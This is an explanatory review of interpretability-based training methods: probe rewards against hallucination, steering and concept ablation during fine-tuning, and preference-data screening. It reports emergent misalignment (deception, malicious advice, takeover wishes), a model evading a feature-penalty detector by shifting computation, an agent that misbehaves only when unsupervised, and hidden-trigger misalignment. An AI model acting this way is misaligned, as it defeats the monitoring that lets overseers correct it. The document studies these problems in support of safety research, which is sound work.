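Prasad and colleagues found that the trained model scored about as well as the original on ten standard benchmarks. Nine of the scores changed by no more than one point. The tenth, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with around 14,000 questions, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. That drop is small, but probably too large to be chance.

Some of the other tests could have missed a decline. The untrained Gemma scored 23.3 on a maths benchmark in Goodfire's evaluation, whereas Google reports 83.8. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting and answer extraction may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a test that fails to measure most of a model's ability could also fail to detect a loss of it. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, both models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, which left little room for a decline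 to show.

The team also checked whether the model had simply become vaguer. Without corrections in the text, it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 comparisons. This suggests that quality did not fall, but it also means a 10% reduction in false claims made little difference to a judge asked to consider accuracy.

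Training had a clearer side effect on true claims that the probe flagged by mistake. The untrained model left between 29% and 44% of these unchanged, while the trained model left almost none. Defending a claim earned no reward, whereas even a poor retraction earned at least 0.065 if it was readable and specific, so the model learned not to defend its claims. In one answer, it cited a real paper on an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic but named the wrong conference. It then retracted too much, saying it didn't recognise the algorithm.

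The corrections derailed about 3% of answers. When asked about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail, later said it had never heard of the case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just said. Many corrections also began with "actually, let me check that", although the model could not check anything and was relying on its memory.

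### Whether the probes still work after training

Goodfire argues that the probes kept working because changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment didn't test that, because the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so changing representations alone could not earn reward. The model could earn more reward only by writing better replies or replies that the frozen copy overrated, and Gemini's checks suggest that it mostly learned to write better ones. The untrained model successfully corrected or retracted 17% of the false claims that the probes caught, and the trained model 52%.

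Gemini isn't a fully independent judge, because its labels also trained the probes. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would learn the mistake and the final evaluation would repeat it. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand but doesn't report an error rate.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether both pairs of probes work on the trained model's own activations, which would let a developer reuse them as monitors without running a second copy of the model. At the same threshold, the first pair, which finds and flags false claims, caught 62% of them in the untrained model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. False alarms rose only from about 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. With corrections in the text, the share caught in the trained model's answers fell to 56%. The corrections may have prevented the errors that were easiest to detect, although the share for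 the untrained model stayed at 62% in the same set-up.

The team used this pair to choose which claims the model trained on, but never included its scores in the reward. The two grading probes are the harder test because training did optimise against them. The team had the trained model write 32 replies to each claim and used these probes to pick one. The chosen replies succeeded about 55% of the time, whether the probes read activations from the frozen copy or from the trained model, so training had apparently changed the activations they use very little.

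However, the grading probes became less useful. On the untrained model, choosing among 32 replies instead of taking the first raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. On the trained model, it raised the rate only from 52% to 55%, though more of the successes were corrections. This may be because the trained model's replies are more alike, or because the probes are worse at telling its good replies from its bad ones. Goodfire cites the gains from choosing among many replies as evidence that the probes still work, but the paper's main chart of those gains uses replies from the untrained model.

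Other experiments add to the evidence that training can make a probe less reliable even when the probe isn't part of the reward. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the performance of a probe fitted on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while the model trained on coding tasks, and that of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a subtler failure in models that learned to bluff on problems they couldn't solve from the information given. The original probe still separated solvable from unsolvable problems, with AUCs of about 0.9 to 0.99. But in one group of models, its average score for unsolvable problems had moved to the "solvable" side of the original threshold, so a monitor would need a new threshold, as in Wehner and Fritz's penalty runs.

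A probe can also seem robust only because the model has barely changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) excludes several models trained by reinforcement learning because their activations were almost identical to those of the original models. Goodfire's model tripled its success at repairing claims, but its next-token predictions in ordinary answers were still very close to the original's, so longer training would be a harder test of the probe.

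### Later uses of probe rewards

No independent team seems to have repeated the hallucination experiment, but others have used similar rewards for different problems. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to stop reasoning models from padding their reasoning after they had effectively reached an answer. They interrupted a model at each step, made it answer immediately, and labelled every step after the first correct answer as padding. They then trained a probe on a frozen copy of the model to recognise those steps. During the model's own training, a solution received no reward if its average probe score was too high.

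On competitive programming problems, the share of solutions that the probe marked as padded fell from 27% to 8%. A separate language model that never saw the probe's scores rated 73% of the reasoning as free of padding, up from 49%. The effect on accuracy depends on the measure. In Parekh and Goyal's main results, the best accuracy reached during training rose from 30% to 37%. In the final test, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 18.3%, a difference of four problems out of 131, which could be chance.

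*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a probe to a frozen small model with labels that cost about $2.43, then used it to grade answers against a list of criteria. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used sparse autoencoder features to choose actions in a model that controls a robot. The features tracked the task, and choosing actions by them produced much higher internal scores than choosing at random, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

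Fel and colleagues used the frozen-copy reward to reduce harmful answers. At the same level of usefulness, their models gave fewer harmful answers than models trained against continuously updated probes, and the original probe worked better afterwards. In a related experiment on reward hacking, letting gradients pass through the score made the original detector much worse, even where the hacking had stopped. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect hacking.

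### From checkable facts to deception

This method suits hallucinations because web search can reveal whether the probes are wrong. McGrath uses this to argue that the model is unlikely to have fooled the evaluation, since it would have had to anticipate what a more capable model would find online. Web search can't check deception probes in the same way, because it can show that a statement is false but not whether the model believed it. Developers therefore usually fit these probes on lies they instructed a model to tell. In the lie-detector experiments, such a probe missed most of the lies models told without instructions.

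The incentives also differ. Goodfire's reward didn't favor false claims, so the model lost no reward by correcting them. The harder case is the one Nanda described, in which deception helps a model complete its task and honesty therefore lowers its reward.

Goodfire's leaders accept these limits. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, said on The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't currently recommend using such techniques to make a model less deceptive. McGrath said developers shouldn't yet use them on frontier models. He would first want something like an auditing game to show that auditors could find problems at least as well as they could without this training.

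Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome because it adapts models for customers in deals that start at seven figures. Balsam pointed out that it also sells monitoring of running models, so a training method that ruined monitoring would destroy one of its own products. That gives the company a reason to check that its own probes still work after training. The hallucination paper tests only those probes, and doesn't report whether a deception probe or an activation oracle not used in the training would work as well on the trained model as on the original.

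## Steering and removing concepts during fine-tuning

Goodfire's hallucination reward changed which answers scored well. Developers can also change the model's activations directly during fine-tuning, by adding a direction, removing one or limiting how far it grows. They usually keep the training data the same but want the model to generalise differently from it.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of these methods address a problem that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to respond with insecure code to coding requests that didn't ask for flaws. The model learned to do this, but it also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed a wish to take over the world when asked unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching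 material, didn't cause it. The model therefore seems to have learned something beyond the code, perhaps to be an assistant that would slip flaws into a user's program.

Many models do not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken safety training a little. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed.

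Other data can cause the problem in much smaller models. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model. They found that 4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 20–26% after training on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice.

A model can fit such data by learning a narrow lesson (write flawed code) or a broad one (be a harmful assistant). Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad lesson requires smaller changes to the weights and is more stable. If a model learns the broad lesson only because it is easier, a developer may be able to prevent this by making the narrow lesson easier to learn.

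### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Chen and colleagues, in an Anthropic fellowship programme, proposed a counterintuitive way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. To find the one for evil, the researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful. They keep the questions for which another model confirms that the answers followed the instructions, and subtract:

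e = average activations over the evil answers − average activations over the helpful answers

Their method, preventative steering, adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning (h′ = h + αe) and stops adding it when training ends. In an invented example, a model predicts the bad training answers best when its activation along the evil direction is 5, but it starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If steering supplies the 4 instead, training doesn't push the weights to change along that direction, and the activation returns to 1 when steering stops. If steering supplies 6, training changes the weights to lower the unsteered activation to −1, so the finished model has less of the trait than it started with.

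Chen and colleagues found that this suppressed traits on data that would normally induce them, with little loss on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) later compared preventative steering with steering the same model after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, using 20 question-and-answer versions of each. They expected this to increase hallucination, because new facts and invented ones both look unfamiliar to the model, so learning to state new facts could make it more likely to state invented ones.

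Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but at very different costs:

| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered in use | 37% |
| Steered during fine-tuning | 79% |

Steering the finished model also substantially reduced its MMLU score. A likely reason is that subtracting the hallucination vector makes the model less likely to state true but unfamiliar facts. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, largely preserved the MMLU score but reduced accuracy by 14 points on the facts that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

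A developer often doesn't know whether a dataset will induce a bad trait, so Chen and Arditi also tried the method on harmless medical data. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, as one would expect from the invented example when steering adds more of a trait than the data would induce. MMLU scores barely changed.

### What preventative steering costs

Kaczér and colleagues ran a broader test with the evil vector on four bad datasets. They measured misaligned answers to general questions, which the method should prevent. They also measured bad answers within the subject of the training data, which the method should not affect, to check whether the model could still learn what the data teach.

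| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steered | Same subject, no steering | Same subject, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut general misalignment by 96.6% on average. The model still learned to write insecure code but mostly didn't learn to give bad legal advice, perhaps because giving such advice depends more on the trait that the vector represents. The vector can therefore block part of what the training was meant to teach, as well as the unintended misalignment. On harmless tasks, the steered model learned arithmetic with redefined symbols about as well as an unsteered one, and answered questions in Faroese better (49% against 42%).

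The method failed in reinforcement learning. With ordinary training, a 3B Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on maths problems. With a weak evil vector it stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own attempts while the vector distorts its activations, whereas in fine-tuning the data supply the answers. Inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction to be evil in the prompt instead of adding a vector to the activations, did no harm in the same test, but it reduced general misalignment in the 7B model much less than the vector did.

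Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results from a method that needs no interpretability. They mixed 5% ordinary helpful conversations into the fine-tuning data, choosing ones that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. This cut general misalignment by 94.3%, left the narrow behaviour intact and didn't impair learning on the harmless tasks. Steering's one advantage was that it produced fewer incoherent answers. With the medical data, for example, 2% of answers were incoherent with steering and 11% with the added conversations.

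Preventative steering can also change behaviour that neither the trait score nor MMLU measures. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested it on three models of up to 14B parameters, fine-tuned to hallucinate or flatter users. At the highest strength, the steered models still scored 70–95% for hallucination, but they were much more likely to refuse harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, the 14B model complied with 91% of such requests without steering and 6% with it. Steering may largely have restored refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened.

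Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. The 14B model complied with more unsafe requests on one benchmark (59%, up from 42%), fewer on another and about the same number on a third. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these effects.

Tang and colleagues suppressed the traits less than Chen and Arditi did, perhaps partly because they steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. Each of Tang and colleagues' results comes from a single run. They also compared steering during fine-tuning with steering at inference time, but the comparison doesn't show which is better, because they applied inference-time steering to the original models, which had never learned the bad traits.

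### Projecting a concept out

Casademunt and colleagues, including Nanda, remove the unwanted concept instead of adding it. Their method is concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT (2025). They find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder, or by taking the main directions in which activations differ before and after ordinary fine-tuning. People then interpret the candidates and choose which to block. During training, the method removes the part of the activation that lies along each chosen direction v, which has length 1:

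h′ = h − (h·v)v

If there are two neurons, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along v, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Later layers receive the same h′ however strong the concept was in h. The gradient along v is therefore zero, so training puts no pressure on the model to strengthen the concept there.

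Schreiber and Goldstein report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on the two models its developers tested, which have 24 and 32 billion parameters. They also say it balances alignment and performance on the intended task better than their own remedy, stopping training early.

The formula for CAFT doesn't fully explain how it works, because zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If the model's value along an evil direction is normally −3 before fine-tuning, setting it to zero has the same effect as adding 3. CAFT would then be a form of preventative steering. Chen and colleagues suggested that this is why CAFT worked for evil and sycophancy in their tests.

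The CAFT team later tested the idea by separating the method's two effects. When the team changed the activations but let gradients through as usual, one model did almost as well as with full CAFT, while a second became as misaligned as with ordinary fine-tuning. Blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit on the second model. The team doesn't know why the models differ, so a developer can't yet predict which mechanism will matter on a new model.

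Blocking gradients works only if the developer knows which directions fine-tuning would change, but preventative steering could work with any vector that produces similar misbehaviour. The vector only has to make it unnecessary for the model to learn the misbehaviour from the training data.

### When training works round the block

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* cites CAFT as evidence that an intervention is more likely to keep working when the data allow another solution. Suppose a model can learn the broad lesson with 5 units of weight change, the narrow lesson with 8, and the broad lesson by some unblocked route with 12. In ordinary training, the model learns the broad lesson because it needs the least change. If the intervention blocks the usual route, the narrow lesson becomes the easiest to learn. But if the data contain no narrow lesson, as in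 Goodfire's pirate example, only the 12-unit route is left, and the model will eventually learn the broad lesson that way.

A model trained on insecure code can learn a narrow solution, but the block can still fail if the broad solution fits the data slightly better. *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that the broad solution reaches a lower loss. If so, long training would keep pushing the model towards the broad solution even after it had learned the task.

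Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, observed such a return. They began by comparing an ordinary Llama model of 8B parameters with a misaligned version and looking for sparse autoencoder features that had changed. They kept a feature only if steering with it made the ordinary model worse and steering against it made the misaligned model better. They then fine-tuned the ordinary model with an extra penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

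λ × (current value − value in a frozen copy)², if the current value is higher, and otherwise zero

If a feature is at 1.0 in the frozen copy and 1.5 in the model being trained, the penalty is 0.25λ. If the feature falls to 0.6, there is no penalty, so the model can still change in harmless ways.

Features found with bad financial advice also worked in five other domains. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across all six. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that this trade-off was better than those they got with preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

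After much longer training, misalignment came back despite the penalty. The evidence suggests that the model had begun to use other features or layers for the same purpose. Unlike in Goodfire's experiment, the frozen copy supplies only a reference value, and the penalty is computed on the model being trained. The model can therefore lower the penalty by moving the computation elsewhere, which is a form of detector evasion. A developer who later audited the model with the same features could wrongly conclude that it was safe. Changes to the method restored only part of the penalty's original effect.

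Schreiber and Goldstein address the same weakness by stopping training early. They tested models at intervals during 40 steps of training on insecure code and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. With one seed, for instance, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 and was not yet misaligned. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping before it appeared kept at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. Early stopping needs no access to activations, and developers could combine it with CAFT or a feature penalty.

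### Blocking the wrong concept

All these methods depend on people or other models choosing the right directions. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) tested what happens when the choice is wrong. They fine-tuned small medical models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. Such models can rely on note templates, separators and other formatting, which may correlate with deaths at one hospital but not at another.

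Mu and Chen had a language model label each sparse autoencoder feature three times, and blocked only the features it labelled every time as formatting or anonymisation artefacts unrelated to mortality. In one configuration, this raised the F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, from 0.26 to 0.30. When they blocked the same number of mortality-related features, performance fell below ordinary fine-tuning, so the improvement depended on which features they blocked. However, one of the larger model's configurations did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on several measures.

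Mu and Chen freeze every layer up to the one where they remove the features, so those layers can't learn to carry the artefacts in another direction. But whatever the autoencoder fails to capture still reaches the later layers, which are trained. No clinician checked the labels, and Mu and Chen acknowledge that some supposed artefacts may carry valid medical information. They removed the artefacts to help the models do better at other institutions, but all the notes came from one, so the study doesn't show whether this worked.

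### Gradient routing

An earlier design avoids having to find a concept in a trained model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, decide in advance where in the network a concept should go. During training, the model processes every text as usual, but for selected data a mask stops the gradients from reaching most of the network. Only the chosen part learns from those examples. In code, each masked layer computes

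output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where a is the activation, m is 1 for the chosen part and 0 elsewhere, and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output always equals a, so the mask affects only what the model learns.

In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry in the list of activations. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they hadn't routed. They call this absorption. A part of the network that has learned something useful for the routed examples also helps with related ones, so the rest of the network has less need to learn the same thing.

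Absorption is useful when developers can label only some of the data they are worried about. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, routed some of those about forests and trees to extra neurons, and then deleted the neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did, but when all were labelled, leaving them out was more robust. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

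The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons initially raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on virology text. Brief further training repaired most of the damage on general text. Even after the model had also trained on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology text, compared with 0.03 on general text. The difference persisted when the 20 words were excluded from the measurement, so the damage extended beyond those words.

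Gradient routing also has a possible advantage over training on an imperfect score. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid. Supervisors could see only some of the outcomes, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it avoided ghosts when supervised and went to nearby ghosts when unsupervised. With routing, the two behaviours developed in separate modules, so the team could use the diamond module alone. At 5% supervision, this did about as well as the other methods with six times as much. Routing worked because the diamond module could act sensibly on its own, which Cloud and colleagues don't expect to be true in general.

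Goodfire lists gradient routing, CAFT and preventative steering among the influences on its own training methods.

### Hidden triggers and larger models

A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to standard questions may still have learned more from fine-tuning than the narrow task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it was substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions when a system prompt about coding made the test resemble the insecure code it was first trained on.

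Preventative steering could leave a similar weakness. The model learns the task while the trait vector is active, so a later prompt that activates the same vector might bring back the behaviour. Developers could check for this by repeating the standard questions in contexts that resemble the training data.

The evidence is also thinnest for the largest models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code caused consistent misalignment only in open models above 200 billion parameters. But Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger model used to test CAFT was also 32 billion, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main experiments used 8 billion. Extending CAFT to larger models would be particularly laborious because people have to interpret a new set of features for each model.

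## Using interpretability to inspect training data before training

Developers can also use interpretability to predict what the training data would teach a model. They can then remove some of the data, or change how much it counts, before the model learns an unwanted concept.

### What a single text would teach

The feature score from Goodfire's pirate-speak example (activation times the inner product of direction and gradient, averaged over tokens) shows how to read a single text. Suppose a model has two neurons, with a maths feature along (1, 0) and a pirate feature along (0, 1), and the text has two tokens:

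| Token | Gradient | Maths activation | Pirate activation | Maths product | Pirate product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | (−0.4, −0.1) | 3 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| "matey" | (0.1, −0.6) | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Average | | | | −0.55 | −0.6 |

A negative score means the loss would fall if the feature were stronger, so training on this text would tend to strengthen both features. But a feature that is inactive on the text scores zero, even if training on the text would lead the model to start using it.

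Deleting the pirate part of the gradient would leave (−0.4, 0) and (0.1, 0), but the model would still have to predict "matey". A real model has many other directions that could help, such as those for sailors or old-fashioned grammar, and later layers can learn to produce pirate words from them. If the pirate direction would have reduced the loss five times as fast as the others, deleting it would slow the learning but not stop it. Goodfire's essay gives no measurements of this, but misalignment returned in much the same way in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's long training runs.

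Changing the data avoids the conflict. Goodfire mentions two ways to do this: generating maths solutions without pirate-speak, or pairing each pirate solution with a plain one and training the model to prefer the plain one.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Preference data are easier to read because each example already contrasts a preferred response with a rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used this contrast to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models. Ai2, the institute that created both, publishes the whole training pipeline, so the Goodfire team could change one part and measure the effect.

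The team ran both answers in each pair through a Llama 3.1 8B model that had not yet trained on the preferences. A sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features read the activations, and the team grouped features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters. For each pair and cluster, they computed

u = (features active only in the preferred answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster

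Suppose a cluster has ten features for refusing requests. If one is active only in the preferred answer and six only in the rejected one, u is −0.5. The team sorted the pairs into 512 groups by what the two answers were about, ignoring which answer was preferred, and compared each group's average u with the average elsewhere. If u averages −0.5 for pairs about weapons and −0.1 for the rest, the difference of −0.4 predicts that training will make the model refuse less often on that topic. Subtracting the average for the rest matters because the preferred answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

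A variant of the method starts from groups of similar prompts instead. It can find narrower patterns, which often appear in only about 0.1% of the data.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs, and measured the same features in its answers before and after. The main method's predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9), and the variant's explained 58%. The predictions and the measurements both relied on the same autoencoder, so the check would miss anything the model learned that the autoencoder doesn't represent. The prompts also came from Dolci, so this was an easier test than predicting behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

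*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the study, argues that this method is better than having a language model read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach. The R² figures don't test that claim, because they compare the predictions with the outcome, not with another method's predictions.

### What the preference data taught

The most serious finding was that Dolci weakened safety training. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request, often because the request was presented as fiction, and the rejected answer refused. Dolci also encouraged heavy formatting, including bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes.

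Other lessons were much narrower. When users asked confused questions about physics, the preferred answers often praised the users. One told a user who was unhappy with existing definitions of a photon that the complaint was "profoundly valid", while the rejected answer gave a definition. On a scale from 1 to 7, praise in answers to such questions rose from 1.32 to 2.18 after training. Results on 15 general sycophancy tests changed little, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

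The model also learned to give more links on sensitive topics, most of them invented. In answers to 100 prompts, the number of links that didn't work rose from 37 to 412. When given a description from a benchmark, the model named the benchmark 25% of the time, up from 8%. Goodfire's oddest discovery, which few developers would think to test for, was a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and their flatulence kills the fish.

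### Removing pairs or changing their weight

A developer who finds that the data teaches an unwanted behaviour can remove the preference pairs that teach it. Bhalla and colleagues did this for safety. They scored every answer along a refusal direction and dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored furthest above the preferred one.

They also tried reward shaping, which keeps every pair but adds a fixed term to the DPO loss:

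−log sigmoid(β × (G₁ − G₂) + λ × (r₁ − r₂))

G₁ and G₂ are, as before, how much training has raised the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The new terms r₁ and r₂ are the answers' refusal scores, and λ is negative if the developer wants more refusals. The strength of a pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 minus the sigmoid. At the start of training G₁ and G₂ are zero, so without the new term this is 0.5 for every pair. With λ = −1, it is 0.12 for a pair that prefers compliance to refusal (r₁ − r₂ = −2) and 0.88 for a pair that prefers refusal (r₁ − r₂ = 2). Reward shaping can therefore strengthen a pair's effect beyond what it would be in ordinary training, whereas filtering can only weaken it.

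The team tested both methods on four models. These are the results for the smallest Llama model and the largest, which used a different preference dataset called Tulu 3:

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO, 5% of pairs removed | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
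| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO, reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Before DPO | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Standard DPO | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DPO, 5% of pairs removed | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DPO, reward shaping | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

Goodfire describes the result as an improvement in both safety and performance, which is true compared with the models before DPO. But compared with standard DPO, reward shaping made all four models refuse more harmless requests. The 7B OLMo model answered only 80.4% of harmless requests, down from 98.0%. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, but filtering seems better for a developer who cares about helpfulness, because it undid the safety damage on all four models and kept most of the accuracy gain. For the two smaller models, the team reports the best of several settings, which may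 make both methods look better than they are.

Steering during DPO worked less well. The team pushed activations away from refusal on some preferred answers, expecting training to compensate by strengthening refusal. Training this way also made later steering along the refusal direction less effective, even when the team recomputed the direction from the trained model. The other methods, including a version that steered on the rejected answers instead, mostly left the direction usable.

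### When a concept can't be separated

Reward shaping assumes that a developer can subtract one concept from the reward without affecting the others. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by trying to reduce one kind of formatting at a time. Most methods reduced the others too. A linear probe for bold text, for example, acted more like a probe for formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because the autoencoder splits bold text into several features and the team used only one.

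Reward shaping barely reduced general sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, and the team found few sycophantic pairs outside the physics cluster. Increasing λ eventually reduced benchmark accuracy without reducing sycophancy further.

The methods worked better on traits the team had planted. In one test, the team rewrote about 5% of the training data to mention goblins, which made the model bring up goblins in about half of its answers. All four methods tested substantially reduced these mentions. But the team built the goblin direction from examples made for that purpose, so the test is better evidence that the methods can remove a known trait than that they can discover an unknown one.

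### Comparison with text filters and a language-model judge

Filters that search the text did slightly better than interpretability on the two narrow behaviours where the team tried both. Removing the 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained certain links reduced the number of broken links from 412 to 354, while the best reward-shaping run reduced it to 399. Broken links were the only one of the study's four narrow behaviours to show a statistically reliable improvement, and the model still produced far more of them than its original 37.

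Neither approach had much effect on the fan fiction. On the team's scale for the genre's typical content, the model scored 3.87 after standard DPO, 3.83 after a keyword filter and 3.91 after the team removed the whole prompt cluster. The team later found a much larger cluster of such stories in the data from an earlier training stage, so inspecting only the preference data wasn't enough. Token filtering and reward shaping with interpretability tools worked better on formatting than removing whole examples by text search, but the methods differed in both the tool used and the amount of text removed.

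In these cases, interpretability was more useful for finding a problem than for fixing it. Once a developer knows about the invented links, a search for web addresses is enough to locate the pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, using an older model, OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with harmless formatting instructions. For 150 such prompts, they subtracted the average activations for the pre-DPO model's answer from those for the post-DPO model's answer, and averaged the differences into one direction. They then computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with that direction. The method extends persona vectors, which Chen and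 colleagues had also used to screen training data.

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Ranking the pairs with a language-model judge or a gradient-based method led to smaller reductions, although both did better than the probe at the smallest filter size. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the team built it from examples of the exact behaviour, while the judge scored only how toxic each answer was.

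According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the post that accompanies the paper, screening the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find suitable prompts, the team had each of the two models answer 8,000 prompts 100 times with the formatting instructions and 100 times without. A language model then scored all 3.2 million answers. For a single dataset, the probe may therefore have cost more than the judge. Building the probe also required a model that had already learned the behaviour, so this method is for repairing a dataset after a failed training run.

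### Wrong labels and lost data

Many of the highest-ranked pairs looked mislabelled. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the preferred and rejected answers instead of removing the pairs, the harmful behaviour fell by 78%, and the score on a maths benchmark dropped slightly.

But the ranking measures whether the preferred response complies or refuses, not whether the preference is right. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers would allow as satire. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, it was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. A filter would remove the poem pair and keep the critique pair, which teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. Filtering didn't worsen the results on a test of excessive refusal, but one test may not show what a developer loses by removing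 8% of the data.

### Incentives to evade the tool

Filtering and reward shaping give the model no reward for evading the tool. In their safety experiments, Bhalla and colleagues computed the refusal scores by running a fixed model on fixed texts and stored them before DPO began, so nothing the trained model did could change them.

The model still learns from any bad pairs that the filter misses. If the filter catches 90% of 10,000 bad pairs, the model trains on the other 1,000. Cundy and Gleave's DPO results suggest that these missed pairs do limited damage when the model learns only from a fixed set of pairs.

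In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a developer can't inspect the data in advance. Goodfire acknowledges that anticipating every interaction between a model and its environment is basically impossible at scale. At the start of its announcement, Goodfire promises to predict what "RL" will amplify, but its experiments used DPO.

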